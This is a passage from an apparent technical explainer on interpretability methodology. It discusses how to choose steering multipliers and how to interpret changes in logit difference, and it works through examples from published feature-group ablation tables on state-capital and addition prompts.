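Weaker steering also adds less error relative to the change in logit difference. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the average error in predicting text grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small, so doubling the strength doubles the change in logit difference but quadruples the added error. In experiments on real models, the error also rose in both directions from the unsteered run, forming a U-shaped curve that levelled off at large strengths.

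Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the strength in two steps. A researcher first finds the largest strength at which the model still works, then picks the value below it that produces the most of the desired concept without losing more than a set amount of quality. This is sensible for controlling a model, but an experiment that measures what a group does shouldn't maximise the effect. It is better to find the safe range first and report the result at every value of the sweep within it.

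The strength can also be adjusted for each prompt. Finlayson and colleagues chose it separately for each internal state so that the state landed in the basin of the target language. When they steered from English to Chinese, this produced 4% more Chinese tokens and 19% fewer tokens in other languages than a fixed strength did. The method works well for getting Chinese text, but it hides how sensitive the model was to begin with, because each case gets whatever strength it needs.

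### Learned multipliers

An earlier line of work had an algorithm choose the multipliers. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, scaled whole activation vectors, such as the output of an MLP at one token position, rather than features. Each vector h becomes

h × (1 + β·α)

where α is a learned number for that location and β is a single setting for the whole model. With β = 0 nothing changes. Training adjusts the α values so that β = 1 favours the correct answer and β = −1 the wrong one. A typical prompt is "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:", where the model has to choose between Berlin and Paris. The training objective also penalises changes to the probabilities of other tokens and pushes most α values towards zero, so that only a few locations change.

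The method needs few parameters. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so scaling one vector per layer and position for a 19-token prompt requires learning 912 numbers. Learning a separate steering vector for each of these locations would require 1,459,200.

However, it did not generalise well. Stoehr and colleagues scored the intervention by how many logits it fell short of the desired ordering of the two answers, averaged over prompts and summed over both settings of β. A score of 0 means the intervention always succeeded.

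| Prompts (GPT-2 Small) | Learned multipliers | Learned steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| New prompts, same wording | 1.57 | 0.12 |
| New wording | 2.66 | 2.16 |

They tested only small models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, on two artificial tasks.

Learned multipliers are a reasonable way to find promising locations, but poor evidence of how important a location is. They are trained to change the logit difference, so a large change on the training prompts is expected. Stoehr and colleagues also note that an effective intervention at one location doesn't prove that the behaviour is localised there, since intervening elsewhere might work just as well. A fairer test would scale the locations found in training by a fixed multiplier on new prompts.

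### Choosing the multiplier after seeing the results

Choosing the best multiplier for each group by hand creates the same bias as training, but the bias is harder to notice. Suppose the unsteered logit difference is 4.1, and two groups contribute 3 and 0.9.

| Group's contribution | Logit difference at α = −1 | Logit difference at α = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.9 | −10.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | −0.4 |

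With a multiplier of −1, only the stronger group changes the answer. If the researcher can choose any multiplier down to −4, both groups change it, and a figure that shows only the new answers makes the groups look equally important. Arora and colleagues' figure for the six groups on the Dallas question is susceptible to this problem, but their single-neuron sweep is not.

Not choosing the multiplier's sign in advance weakens the test further. The answer could change at a large positive multiplier if the group lowers the Austin logit, or at a negative multiplier if the group raises it. If either change counts as a success, the experiment can no longer show that the researcher was wrong about the group's role.

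Trying many multipliers also produces more chance successes. If a group with no real role had a 5% chance of passing the test at each of 17 multipliers, and the results were independent, it would pass at least once 58% of the time. Neighbouring multipliers usually give similar results, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Any random control groups therefore need the same search over multipliers. Choosing the best end layer for each group adds more attempts.

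Researchers can avoid fitting the multiplier to the results they report by choosing it on one set of prompts and reporting results on another. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to measure their effects. They also state which analyses they planned in advance and which they added later, including the tests at one and five times the maximum activation. Where the step sizes depended on the evaluation prompts, they call the results descriptive. Many circuit-tracing studies use only one prompt, which can't be split this way. The researcher can still fix the multiplier and the expected direction of the change before running the experiment, and publish the results for every multiplier tested.

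## What a change in logit difference means

Raising the logit difference by 1 multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 2.7. The reason is that the softmax function divides e^logit by the same total for every token. For two possible answers A and B, that total cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

p(A) ÷ p(B) = e^(logit(A) − logit(B))

This ratio is the odds of A against B, and its natural logarithm is the logit difference. A reader can therefore calculate the logit difference from two published probabilities, even if the paper gives no logits. In the table, A and B are the only plausible answers.

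| Logit difference | Odds of A against B | Probability of A | Probability of A after a change of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 21% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2.3 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 96% |
| 4.6 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 99.6% |

Every row multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the gain in probability ranges from 23 percentage points to less than one.

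When Arora and colleagues set ADAG's "Dallas Texas" group to zero on the Dallas question, the probability of Austin fell from 96.5% to 52.7% and the probability of Texas rose from about 1.6% to 3.4%. The odds of Austin against Texas fell from about 60 to 15.5, so the logit difference fell from 4.1 to 2.7. Most of the probability that Austin lost went to Oklahoma and Atlanta, which are not part of this logit difference.

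### Why researchers prefer it to probability or accuracy

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because contributions to the residual stream add up, whereas their effect on a probability depends on the probability's starting value. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

Log probability, the logarithm of one answer's probability, avoids part of this problem but has a ceiling. Once an answer is nearly certain, its log probability can hardly rise, even if its logit keeps rising relative to the others. Log probability also can't distinguish a component that favours one name, such as "Mary", from one that makes every name more likely. Subtracting the logit of a second name, such as "John", from the logit of the first removes any effect that raises both equally.

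Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right, so a group that moves the logit difference from 4 to 0.5 has no effect on accuracy, while one that moves it from 0.1 to −0.1 seems decisive. In a real example, Arora and colleagues set ADAG's "state name bias" group to zero on three questions about state capitals. They don't list the unsteered results for the last two questions, so those are estimated here from groups that had almost no effect when steered.

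| Correct answer | Capital's logit minus state's | Probability of the capital | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4.1 → 5.2 | 96.5% → 94.1% | Austin, unchanged |
| Sacramento | about 4.5 → 3.8 | about 94% → 74% | Sacramento, unchanged |
| Atlanta | about −0.6 → 0.2 | about 34% → 44% | Georgia → Atlanta |

The logit difference changes by roughly 1 in every row, but accuracy changes only for Atlanta, where the two answers started close together. For Austin, the probability and the logit difference move in opposite directions because other tokens gain probability.

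The choice of measure can also determine which components a researcher finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared measures on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found two attention heads (units within an attention block) that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on an altered sentence and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the original sentence. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

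In the altered sentence, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, so the researchers missed it when they used probability, but they found both heads when they used the logit difference. With a stronger alteration that replaced all the names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they found neither head using probability.

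Group scaling has the same problem. If an answer already has almost no probability, a group that suppresses it further will seem to do nothing.

Probability can also exaggerate differences between parts of a prompt. In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Someone using only probability would therefore have much more reason to think that the model processes the fact at the last token.

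Later work mostly keeps the logit difference for questions with two clear answers. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends comparing a correct token with a distractor. The exceptions often involve questions with several right answers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) explains that adding up the logits of all the right answers isn't meaningful, because logits have no fixed zero. It instead subtracts the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. Averaging the logits within each group is also possible, but the paper calls this "not entirely satisfying". For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a similar average, comparing the change in the correct option's logit with the average change over all four options.

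Probability differences also appear where a logit difference would work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the probability of the wrong label from that of the right one, although the only labels are "True" and "False". The probability difference is easy to read, but the same change in the logits will again change it less when the model is already confident.

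Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's entire output probability distribution before and after an intervention. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that a change in logit difference can have either sign, so helpful and harmful changes may cancel, which cannot happen with KL divergence. However, KL divergence doesn't show which answer gained, and it includes changes unrelated to the question. It is a useful second measure for group scaling, but the logit difference is the better test of a claim about two particular answers.

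### What attribution predicts

The rule that scaling a group changes the logit difference by about (α − 1) times the group's contribution comes from the chain rule. Let L(α) be the logit difference when every feature in the group has α times its ordinary activation v. Each scaled activation, αv, grows by v for each unit of α, so

slope of L at α = 1 = sum over the group of v × ∂L/∂v

The right-hand side is the group's total attribution to the logit difference, A, as long as each gradient holds the other members of the group fixed. Linear extrapolation predicts a change of (α − 1) × A, so ablating the group should change the logit difference by −A, and doubling the group should change it by +A. Researchers can compute A by subtracting the group's attribution to answer B's logit from its attribution to answer A's logit.

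The model's last step gives good reason to expect the logit difference to change linearly as a group of features is scaled. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models represent cause and contrast, describes a "logit difference direction", a vector whose dot product with the final hidden state equals the logit difference. Apart from normalisation, doubling what a group adds directly to that state doubles its direct contribution to the logit difference.

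Experiments with added vectors support the prediction over a limited range. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would make certain statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. They added a steering vector at different strengths and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, as it would if the log odds changed linearly with strength. A formula based on this linear relationship, and on the number of examples in the prompt, had an average correlation of 0.98 with the results at strengths left out of the fitting.

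The pattern held for strengths between −3 and 3 on some personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on others. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted their formula to averages over many questions, which can look smoother than the results for any single question. Given their results, it is reasonable to start by assuming a straight line when scaling a group, but each new experiment has to test that assumption.

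The attributions may also differ from the true slope. Arora and colleagues compute them in a simplified version of Llama that treats each nonlinear function and attention pattern as a fixed multiplier. Where the model multiplies two varying numbers, they halve the gradient so that the attributions still add up to the final score. If a group supplies both numbers, scaling it by α multiplies their product by α². The slope of α² at α = 1 is 2, but the halved gradient gives 1. The attributions are useful for dividing up a score, but a measured slope is safer for predicting the result of steering.

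### A test on 18 + 24

ADAG's results on addition show how well the predicted symmetry holds. Arora and colleagues scaled each of the 57 groups in the graph for 18 + 24 by 0 and by 2 and listed the five most likely answers. The top answer was always 42, and the second was always 18, the first number in the question.

Steering has clear effects on the logit difference "42 minus 18". The tables have no unsteered row, but about a third of the groups have almost no effect at either multiplier. In those groups' rows, the probability of 42 is either 92.2% or 93.0%, and the probability of 18 is either 7.6% or 6.7%. The unsteered difference must therefore be about 2.5 to 2.6, and the calculations below use 2.56.

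Two numbers summarise each group's results. Half the difference between the values at scales 2 and 0 estimates the slope A without using the unsteered value, 2.56. Subtracting 2.56 from the average of those two values measures the bend, which is zero if the response is a straight line.

| Group and its label | Difference at 0 | Difference at 2 | Estimated slope | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C180, correct large addition | 0.88 | 4.70 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
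| C5, first operand 86 | 1.50 | 3.62 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| C191, not[number 52] | 3.38 | 1.75 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| C254, sums near 142 | 4.25 | 1.12 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| C2, first operand echo | 1.13 | about 5.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| C18, correct even sums | 1.50 | 2.63 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| C155, correct small sums | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The first four groups fit the prediction well. C180 supports 42 over 18, and removing it cuts the odds from about 13 to 2.4. C254 inhibits this difference, so removing it raises the odds to about 70. This may be because its neurons favour 142 or other large sums at the expense of 42, but the table can't confirm this.

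Setting C18's multiplier to 0 reduces the model's preference for 42, but doubling C18 has almost no effect, possibly because later layers already use as much of its signal as they can. For C155, setting the multiplier to 0 and doubling the group each lower the logit difference by about 0.4, so the effect is not linear. Equal changes in both directions can be a sign of general damage, so this is weak evidence that C155 has a specific role in preferring 42.

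Of the 57 groups, 13 change the logit difference by more than 0.5 at one or both multipliers. Nine of these move it in opposite directions at 0 and 2, as predicted. The other four, including C18, lower it by 0.8 to 1.1 at 0 but raise it by less than 0.2 at 2. The linear prediction is therefore usually right about the direction of the effect but unreliable about its size. Since ADAG doesn't list each group's attribution to this difference, the results can show only whether the effects at 0 and 2 are symmetric, not whether attribution predicts the slope.

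Changes in logit difference can also cast doubt on a group's label. Removing C2 lowers the odds of 42 against 18 from about 13 to 3, and doubling it raises them to over 300. Its label, "first operand echo", suggests the opposite, that C2 makes the model repeat 18 and that removing it should help 42. The label may have the wrong sign, or it may describe the group's usual role across many additions but not its role here. C113, labelled "sums near 42", also behaves unexpectedly. Removing it raises the logit difference slightly, to 2.87, and doubling it lowers the difference to 2.13, so on this question the group weakly favours 18 over 42.

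Multiplying C180 by 0 or 2 never changes the top answer, but a negative multiplier might. With an unsteered difference of 2.56 and a slope of 1.9, the two answers should be equally likely at α = 1 − 2.56 ÷ 1.9, or about −0.35. The lack of a changed answer in the published tables is therefore better explained by the choice of multipliers than by the group being unimportant.

### Steps caused by rounding

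Nearly all the logit differences in these tables are close to multiples of 0.125. The most common values are 2.50 and 2.63, followed by 2.38 and 2.75. Real effects would not usually be spaced so regularly.

The likely cause is bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range can differ only by a multiple of 0.125. The top answer's probabilities also fit this explanation, because they appear to be multiples of 1/256, the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1. For example, 92.2% is 236/256 and 93.0% is 238/256. This is an inference from the tables, because Arora and colleagues don't state the number format.

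If the inference is right, a tiny real change can appear as a change of 0.125 by pushing one logit over a rounding boundary, or as a change of 0.25 by pushing the two logits over boundaries in opposite directions. At each multiplier, around 40 of the 57 groups have a logit difference between 2.375 and 2.75, so ranking these groups by effect size would mean little. The effects of C180 and C254 are more than ten steps each, far too large for rounding to explain.

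Rounding small probabilities for printing adds a separate error. When C2 is doubled, the printed probability of 18 is 0.3%, so the actual probability could be anywhere from 0.25% to 0.35%, and the logit difference anywhere from about 5.65 to 6.0. Researchers can avoid both problems by running the model in 32-bit precision and saving the logits themselves. Converting 16-bit logits to 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits.

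### Normalised scores

A change of 1 may be large for one prompt and small for another, so researchers often divide it by a reference gap. The usual reference comes from a pair of prompts with different answers, called clean and corrupted. For the answers Austin and Sacramento, the clean prompt could mention Dallas and the corrupted one Oakland. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calculates the gap as

gap = LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)

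where LD is the logit difference "Austin minus Sacramento" on each prompt. Zhang and Nanda use this gap to normalise their patching results. Applied to steering on the clean prompt, the same idea gives

normalised score = (LD(steered) − LD(corrupted)) ÷ gap

A score of 1 means steering didn't change the logit difference, and a score of 0 means it had as much effect as replacing Dallas with Oakland. If the logit difference is 5 on the clean prompt, −5 on the corrupted prompt and 0 in the steered run, the score is 0.5.

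The score can go below 0 or above 1, so it is not a true percentage. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the same behaviour in a related score, the share of the full model's logit difference that remains after researchers ablate part of the model. A negative share means the wrong answer has the higher logit after ablation, and a share above 100% means the logit difference in favour of the right answer is larger in the ablated model than in the full model.

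Small unsteered differences are a more serious problem because dividing by them makes ordinary changes look very large. The "state name bias" group raised the logit difference by about 1.1 on the Austin question and 0.9 on the Atlanta question. As percentages of the size of the unsteered difference, these increases are about 27% and 140%. The Atlanta percentage is five times as high, even though the increase was slightly smaller, because the two logits were nearly equal before steering.

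In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found much more extreme cases. They selected the connections in GPT-2 Small that seemed most important for choosing between singular and plural verbs, and tested how well these reproduced the full model's behaviour. Their error score is 0 for a perfect match. On one sentence it was 0.27 with 31 connections, but rose to around 80 when they included more.

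The extreme scores usually came from sentences where the full model's gap was close to zero. Before division by this gap, the errors on these sentences tended to be smaller than on others. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that the normalisation, rather than missing connections, causes most of the extreme scores. They measured differences in probability, but dividing a logit difference by a small gap has the same effect.

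One remedy is to exclude prompts with a tiny clean logit difference. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which measures how much a corrupted reasoning step lowers a model's confidence, excludes examples where this difference is below 0.000001 after rescaling. This threshold prevents division by zero but does little else, since a difference of 0.01 would pass it, and dividing by 0.01 multiplies every change by 100.

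The order of averaging and dividing matters more. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, calculates a ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios. Arora and colleagues, in their work on neurons, average the changes and the gaps first, then divide one average by the other. An invented example with three prompts shows the difference.

| Prompt | Gap | Drop caused by steering | Drop ÷ gap |
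|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |

The three ratios average 363%, almost all of it from the third prompt. Dividing the average drop by the average gap gives 55%, which describes the first two prompts much better. The second method is the safer default for steering experiments. Publishing the unnormalised logit differences too lets readers see which prompts had small gaps.

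## Ways a logit difference misleads

A logit difference compares only two of the tokens the model might output, so a researcher can measure it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The appendix to *ADAG* contains examples of most of the common mistakes. There, Arora and colleagues list Llama's five most likely tokens after zeroing each group of neurons on the questions whose answers are Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta.

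The unsteered values below are again estimates, except for the 96.5% for Austin. They come from the row for a group labelled "not[factual city answers]", which seems to have almost no effect on these questions. Changes in logit difference of about 0.25 or less may be due to rounding.

| Correct answer | Capital | State | Other likely tokens | Capital minus state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 96.5% | Texas 1.6% | The 0.7%, Oklahoma 0.6% | 4.1 |
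| Sacramento | 93.8% | California 1.0% | Los 3.2%, The 1.2% | 4.5 |
| Atlanta | 33.6% | Georgia 62.9% | GA 0.7%, Augusta 0.5% | −0.6 |

### Probability can go to a third token

Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group nearly halves the probability of Austin but leaves the logit difference between Austin and Texas at 2.7, because most of the lost probability goes to Oklahoma (now 22.1%) and Atlanta (11.8%). Someone who saw only the logit difference would think the model was still confident in its original answer.

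A second number reveals the problem. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure steering with two log odds. For single-token answers A and B, these are

preference = ln( p(A) ÷ p(B) )

utility = ln( (p(A) + p(B)) ÷ (1 − p(A) − p(B)) )

Preference is the ordinary logit difference. Utility compares the total probability of the two answers with the probability of everything else.

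| Group set to zero | Austin minus Texas | Total for Austin and Texas | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 98.1% | 3.9 |
| Capital city initiation | 2.2 | 97.2% | 3.5 |
| Dallas Texas | 2.7 | 56.1% | 0.2 |

Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowers Austin's probability much more than zeroing "capital city initiation" does, even though it changes the logit difference less. Zeroing "capital city initiation" leaves Austin at 87.9% and moves most of the lost probability to Texas, whereas zeroing "Dallas Texas" moves most of it to tokens that the logit difference leaves out.

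The word "utility" can mislead here. Xu and colleagues chose it because they wanted to know whether a steered model still produces coherent text that fits the task. Oklahoma and Atlanta are coherent answers to a question about capitals, so low utility on the Dallas question means only that the model has moved to answers outside the pair.

Large multipliers are likely to reduce utility somewhat, regardless of what the group does. In experiments with Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Xu and colleagues found that utility generally peaked close to zero steering and declined as the strength grew in either direction. Steering can also favor tokens that aren't answers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found ranges of strength where the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, such as a dash or a full stop.

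### The choice of answer B decides what the experiment tests

The difference between the Austin and Texas logits tests whether the model gets from the state to its capital. It is a poor test of whether the model identified the right state, because a model that identified the wrong state would not be expected to answer Texas.

Oklahoma is better for that purpose. The last column of the next table compares Austin with all other tokens combined, using ln( p(Austin) ÷ (1 − p(Austin)) ).

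| Group set to zero | Austin minus Texas | Austin minus Oklahoma | Austin against all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Capital city initiation | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Dallas Texas | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| State name bias | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Zeroing "capital city initiation" lowers the Austin minus Texas logit difference by 1.9 but barely changes Austin minus Oklahoma. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowers Austin minus Texas by 1.4 and Austin minus Oklahoma by 4.2. Both results fit the labels, since the "capital city initiation" group seems to favour capitals over states and the "Dallas Texas" group seems to identify the state. A study that used only one of these comparisons would have badly misjudged the importance of one group.

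The Sacramento question can mislead in a similar way. The second most likely answer is "Los", presumably the start of "Los Angeles", rather than the state, California. Zeroing the "Los Angeles California" group leaves the logit difference Sacramento minus California almost unchanged, at 4.6, but lowers Sacramento minus Los from 3.4 to 2.5.

Researchers should choose B before steering, either from the hypothesis or from the most likely tokens in the unsteered run. Picking whichever token gained most after steering exaggerates the effect, because in a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens some token will always have gained. If there is no obvious candidate for B, researchers can compare A with all other tokens, but changes in wording and format also affect this measure.

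### The difference can rise while the answer gets weaker

Zeroing the "state name bias" group raises the Austin minus Texas logit difference by about 1.1, although Austin becomes slightly less likely. The difference rises because the probability of Texas falls by about two thirds. The probability of "The" rises from 0.7% to 2.8%.

The change in a logit difference equals the change in the log probability of token A minus the change in the log probability of token B. Listing these two changes separately shows how much of the change came from each token.

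| Question ("state name bias" set to zero) | Change in ln p(capital) | Change in ln p(state) | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | −0.03 | −1.16 | +1.14 |
| Sacramento | −0.23 | +0.53 | −0.77 |
| Atlanta | +0.26 | −0.62 | +0.88 |

Almost all of the effect on the Austin question, and about 70% of it on the Atlanta question, comes from the change in the state's logit. On these two questions, the group is therefore better described as supporting the state's name than as opposing the capital.

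By comparison, zeroing the group labelled "not[southern capitals]" raises the Austin minus Texas logit difference by only 0.3, but it raises the probability of Austin to 98.4%. Zeroing the other group changed the logit difference more, yet made the right answer less likely.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that general damage to the model can produce the same false impression of improvement. If the wrong answer starts out ahead, anything that makes the model's output more uniform will shrink that lead and raise the logit difference. This could happen on the Atlanta question, where Georgia starts out ahead of Atlanta. However, flattening the output can only bring the logit difference up to zero. Zeroing "state name bias" raises it from −0.6 to about 0.25, so flattening can't be the whole explanation.

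The log probability of Austin can fall because its logit fell or because the logit of some other token rose. Comparing the logits between runs shows which happened, but only if they have the same zero point in both runs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, which removes any shift shared by all tokens.

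### Whether the answer flips depends on where it started

A small change in the logit difference can flip the top answer if the two answers start close together, as zeroing "state name bias" does on the Atlanta question. Zeroing the group "capital city first token" flips the answer from the capital to the state on the Austin and Sacramento questions. On the Atlanta question, it lowers the logit difference by more than 5, but the top answer doesn't change because it was already Georgia, so counting flips would miss this much larger effect.

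Comparing flip rates between groups therefore gives strange results:

| Group set to zero | Questions where the top answer changed | Changes in logit difference (Austin, Sacramento, Atlanta) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city first token | 2 of 3 | below −9 on the first two, below −5 on the third |
| State name bias | 1 of 3 | +1.1, −0.8, +0.9 |
| Capital city initiation | 0 of 3 | −1.9, −0.4, −1.0 |

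"Capital city initiation" has the lowest flip rate, although its largest effect is bigger than any effect of "state name bias".

Flip rates from different sets of prompts are just as hard to compare. Suppose zeroing a group lowers the logit difference by 1 on every prompt. If 40 of 100 prompts start with a difference between 0 and 1, the flip rate is 40%. If only 5 do, it is 5%, although the group has the same effect in both sets. Flip rates are still worth knowing because they describe what a user would notice, but they should be reported with the starting differences. It also helps to count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips separately.

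### Averages can hide opposite effects

Zeroing "state name bias" raises the logit difference by about 1 on two of the three questions and lowers it by 0.8 on the third. The average change, +0.4, is smaller than the change on any single question and doesn't show that the direction varies.

| Group set to zero | Austin | Sacramento | Atlanta | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State name bias | +1.1 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
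| Not[major city capitals] | +0.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Capital city initiation | −1.9 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

"Not[major city capitals]" has almost the same average, but its effect is never clearly negative, so it is reasonable to say that this group tends to work against the capital. For "state name bias", the direction depends on the question, and three questions are too few to explain why. The group may contain neurons that favour some state names and oppose others.

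This kind of variation is common in interventions on language models. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes it for additive steering, where a vector that works on average often has little effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Each pair of contrasting training examples gives one difference in activations, and across 36 sets of two-choice questions, Braun found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed the same way.

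Rushing and Nanda found similar variation when they replaced the output of single attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, with output from unrelated text. They plotted the effect on 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads. For some heads, the direct contribution to the right token's logit hardly predicted how much that logit changed. Two of the heads looked orderly on average, but their effects varied greatly from token to token.

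The simplest remedy is to plot one point per prompt. If there are too many prompts for that, the standard deviation and the share of prompts with a positive change are good substitutes. For "state name bias", the standard deviation of the three changes is about 1.0, more than twice the average.

### Normalisation can shrink every difference

A logit difference can fall towards zero even if the steered group has no preference between A and B. The cause is the normalisation step before the final matrix. In Llama, this step divides the residual stream vector x by its overall size. Ignoring some fixed weights, which can be absorbed into the final matrix,

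logit difference = √d × (w·x) ÷ |x|

where d is the number of coordinates, |x| is the length of x, and w is the final matrix's row for A minus its row for B. Now suppose steering adds a vector u that is orthogonal to w and therefore favours neither answer. The product w·x stays the same, but the length changes:

new difference = old difference × |x| ÷ |x + u|

If u is also orthogonal to x and k times as long, the length grows by a factor of √(1 + k²). A logit difference of 4 then shrinks as follows.

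| Length of u relative to x | New logit difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 |

The difference never reaches zero, however long u is. A fall from 4 to 0.4 may therefore look like an almost complete reversal of the model's preference when the model has only become less certain. To reverse the preference, steering has to add something that favours B.

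Some neurons seem to have this role in unsteered models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a final-layer neuron with a large output vector that has almost no direct effect on the logits. Intervening on it sharply increased the value that the normalisation divides by, which made the model's output more uniform but left the order of the tokens largely the same. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) explains how. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but the final matrix maps about a dozen directions to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost entirely into those directions. If a feature group includes such a neuron, doubling the group could shrink the logit difference for any pair of answers.

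#### Ablation can have the opposite effect

Removing a vector usually shortens the residual stream, which enlarges the remaining logit differences. Rushing and Nanda give a formula for the case where nothing after the ablated component reacts except the final normalisation. They apply it to one logit, but it works equally well for a difference:

change = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × L + (S ÷ S′) × D

Here L is the unsteered logit difference, S and S′ are the sizes used for normalisation before and after the ablation, and D is the change in the component's direct contribution.

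Suppose a group contributes 0.3 to a logit difference of 4, and zeroing it shortens the residual stream by 10%. S ÷ S′ is then about 1.11, and D is −0.3. The first term is +0.44 and the second is −0.33, so the difference rises by 0.11. A researcher would conclude that the group opposes A, although it directly supports A.

Rushing and Nanda observed this in practice. When they zeroed an attention head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation size fell on every one of the 2% of tokens where the head had directly helped the correct answer most. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

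#### Detecting the shrinkage

The most direct check is to repeat the steered run with the normalisation sizes fixed at their unsteered values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this in GPT-2 Small to study backup components, which take over when others fail. The procedure first replays the saved sizes in a normal run to check that the logits match to within 0.001, then replays them in the ablated run. Fixing the sizes raised the method's score for identifying backups from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. Normalisation had therefore slightly obscured the backup effect rather than creating it.

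Published probabilities allow a rougher check for shrinkage. Pure shrinkage would multiply every logit difference by the same factor and leave the order of the tokens unchanged. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" feature group multiplies the logit difference Austin minus Texas by about 0.7 but Austin minus Oklahoma by about 0.2, and it moves Oklahoma ahead of Texas. Normalisation may contribute to this result, but it cannot explain it alone.

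### The same difference can come from different computations

You can't tell from a change in logit difference whether steering altered an intermediate step or raised an answer's logit directly. Suppose steering a group makes Llama prefer "Sacramento" on the Dallas question. The group might represent the state, so that the model now retrieves the capital of California, or steering might directly raise the logit of "Sacramento".

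Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task that separates these explanations. They trained language models with seven billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. They edited the internal representation of one written state but left the text unchanged. If the model used the edited state, it should answer with the result of applying the next move to that state. It did so 80% and 91% of the time in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for control edits in other directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

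They also steered the model with an added vector built from its attention heads. On the version where direct editing had worked 80% of the time, the vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples. The answers alone don't show how differently the two methods changed the residual stream. Their changes had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and most of the vector lay outside the directions that the researchers had found to represent the state. Shih and colleagues note that later layers could still convert one change into the other.

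For the Dallas question, a second question can help test whether a group of features represents Texas. Steering such a group should also affect the answer to "What is the largest city in the state containing Dallas?" If steering changes the capital the model gives but has no effect on related questions like this one, the group probably acts on the answer and not on the state. Testing a related question is much more informative than measuring the original logit difference more precisely.

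### The sign depends on two subtractions

Reporting a change in logit difference requires choosing which answer comes first in the subtraction and which run comes first. A paper can report the effect of zeroing "state name bias" on the Austin question using any combination of these choices.

| What the paper subtracts | Result |
|---|---|
| Austin minus Texas, steered minus unsteered | +1.1 |
| Texas minus Austin, steered minus unsteered | −1.1 |
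| Austin minus Texas, unsteered minus steered | −1.1 |
| Texas minus Austin, unsteered minus steered | +1.1 |

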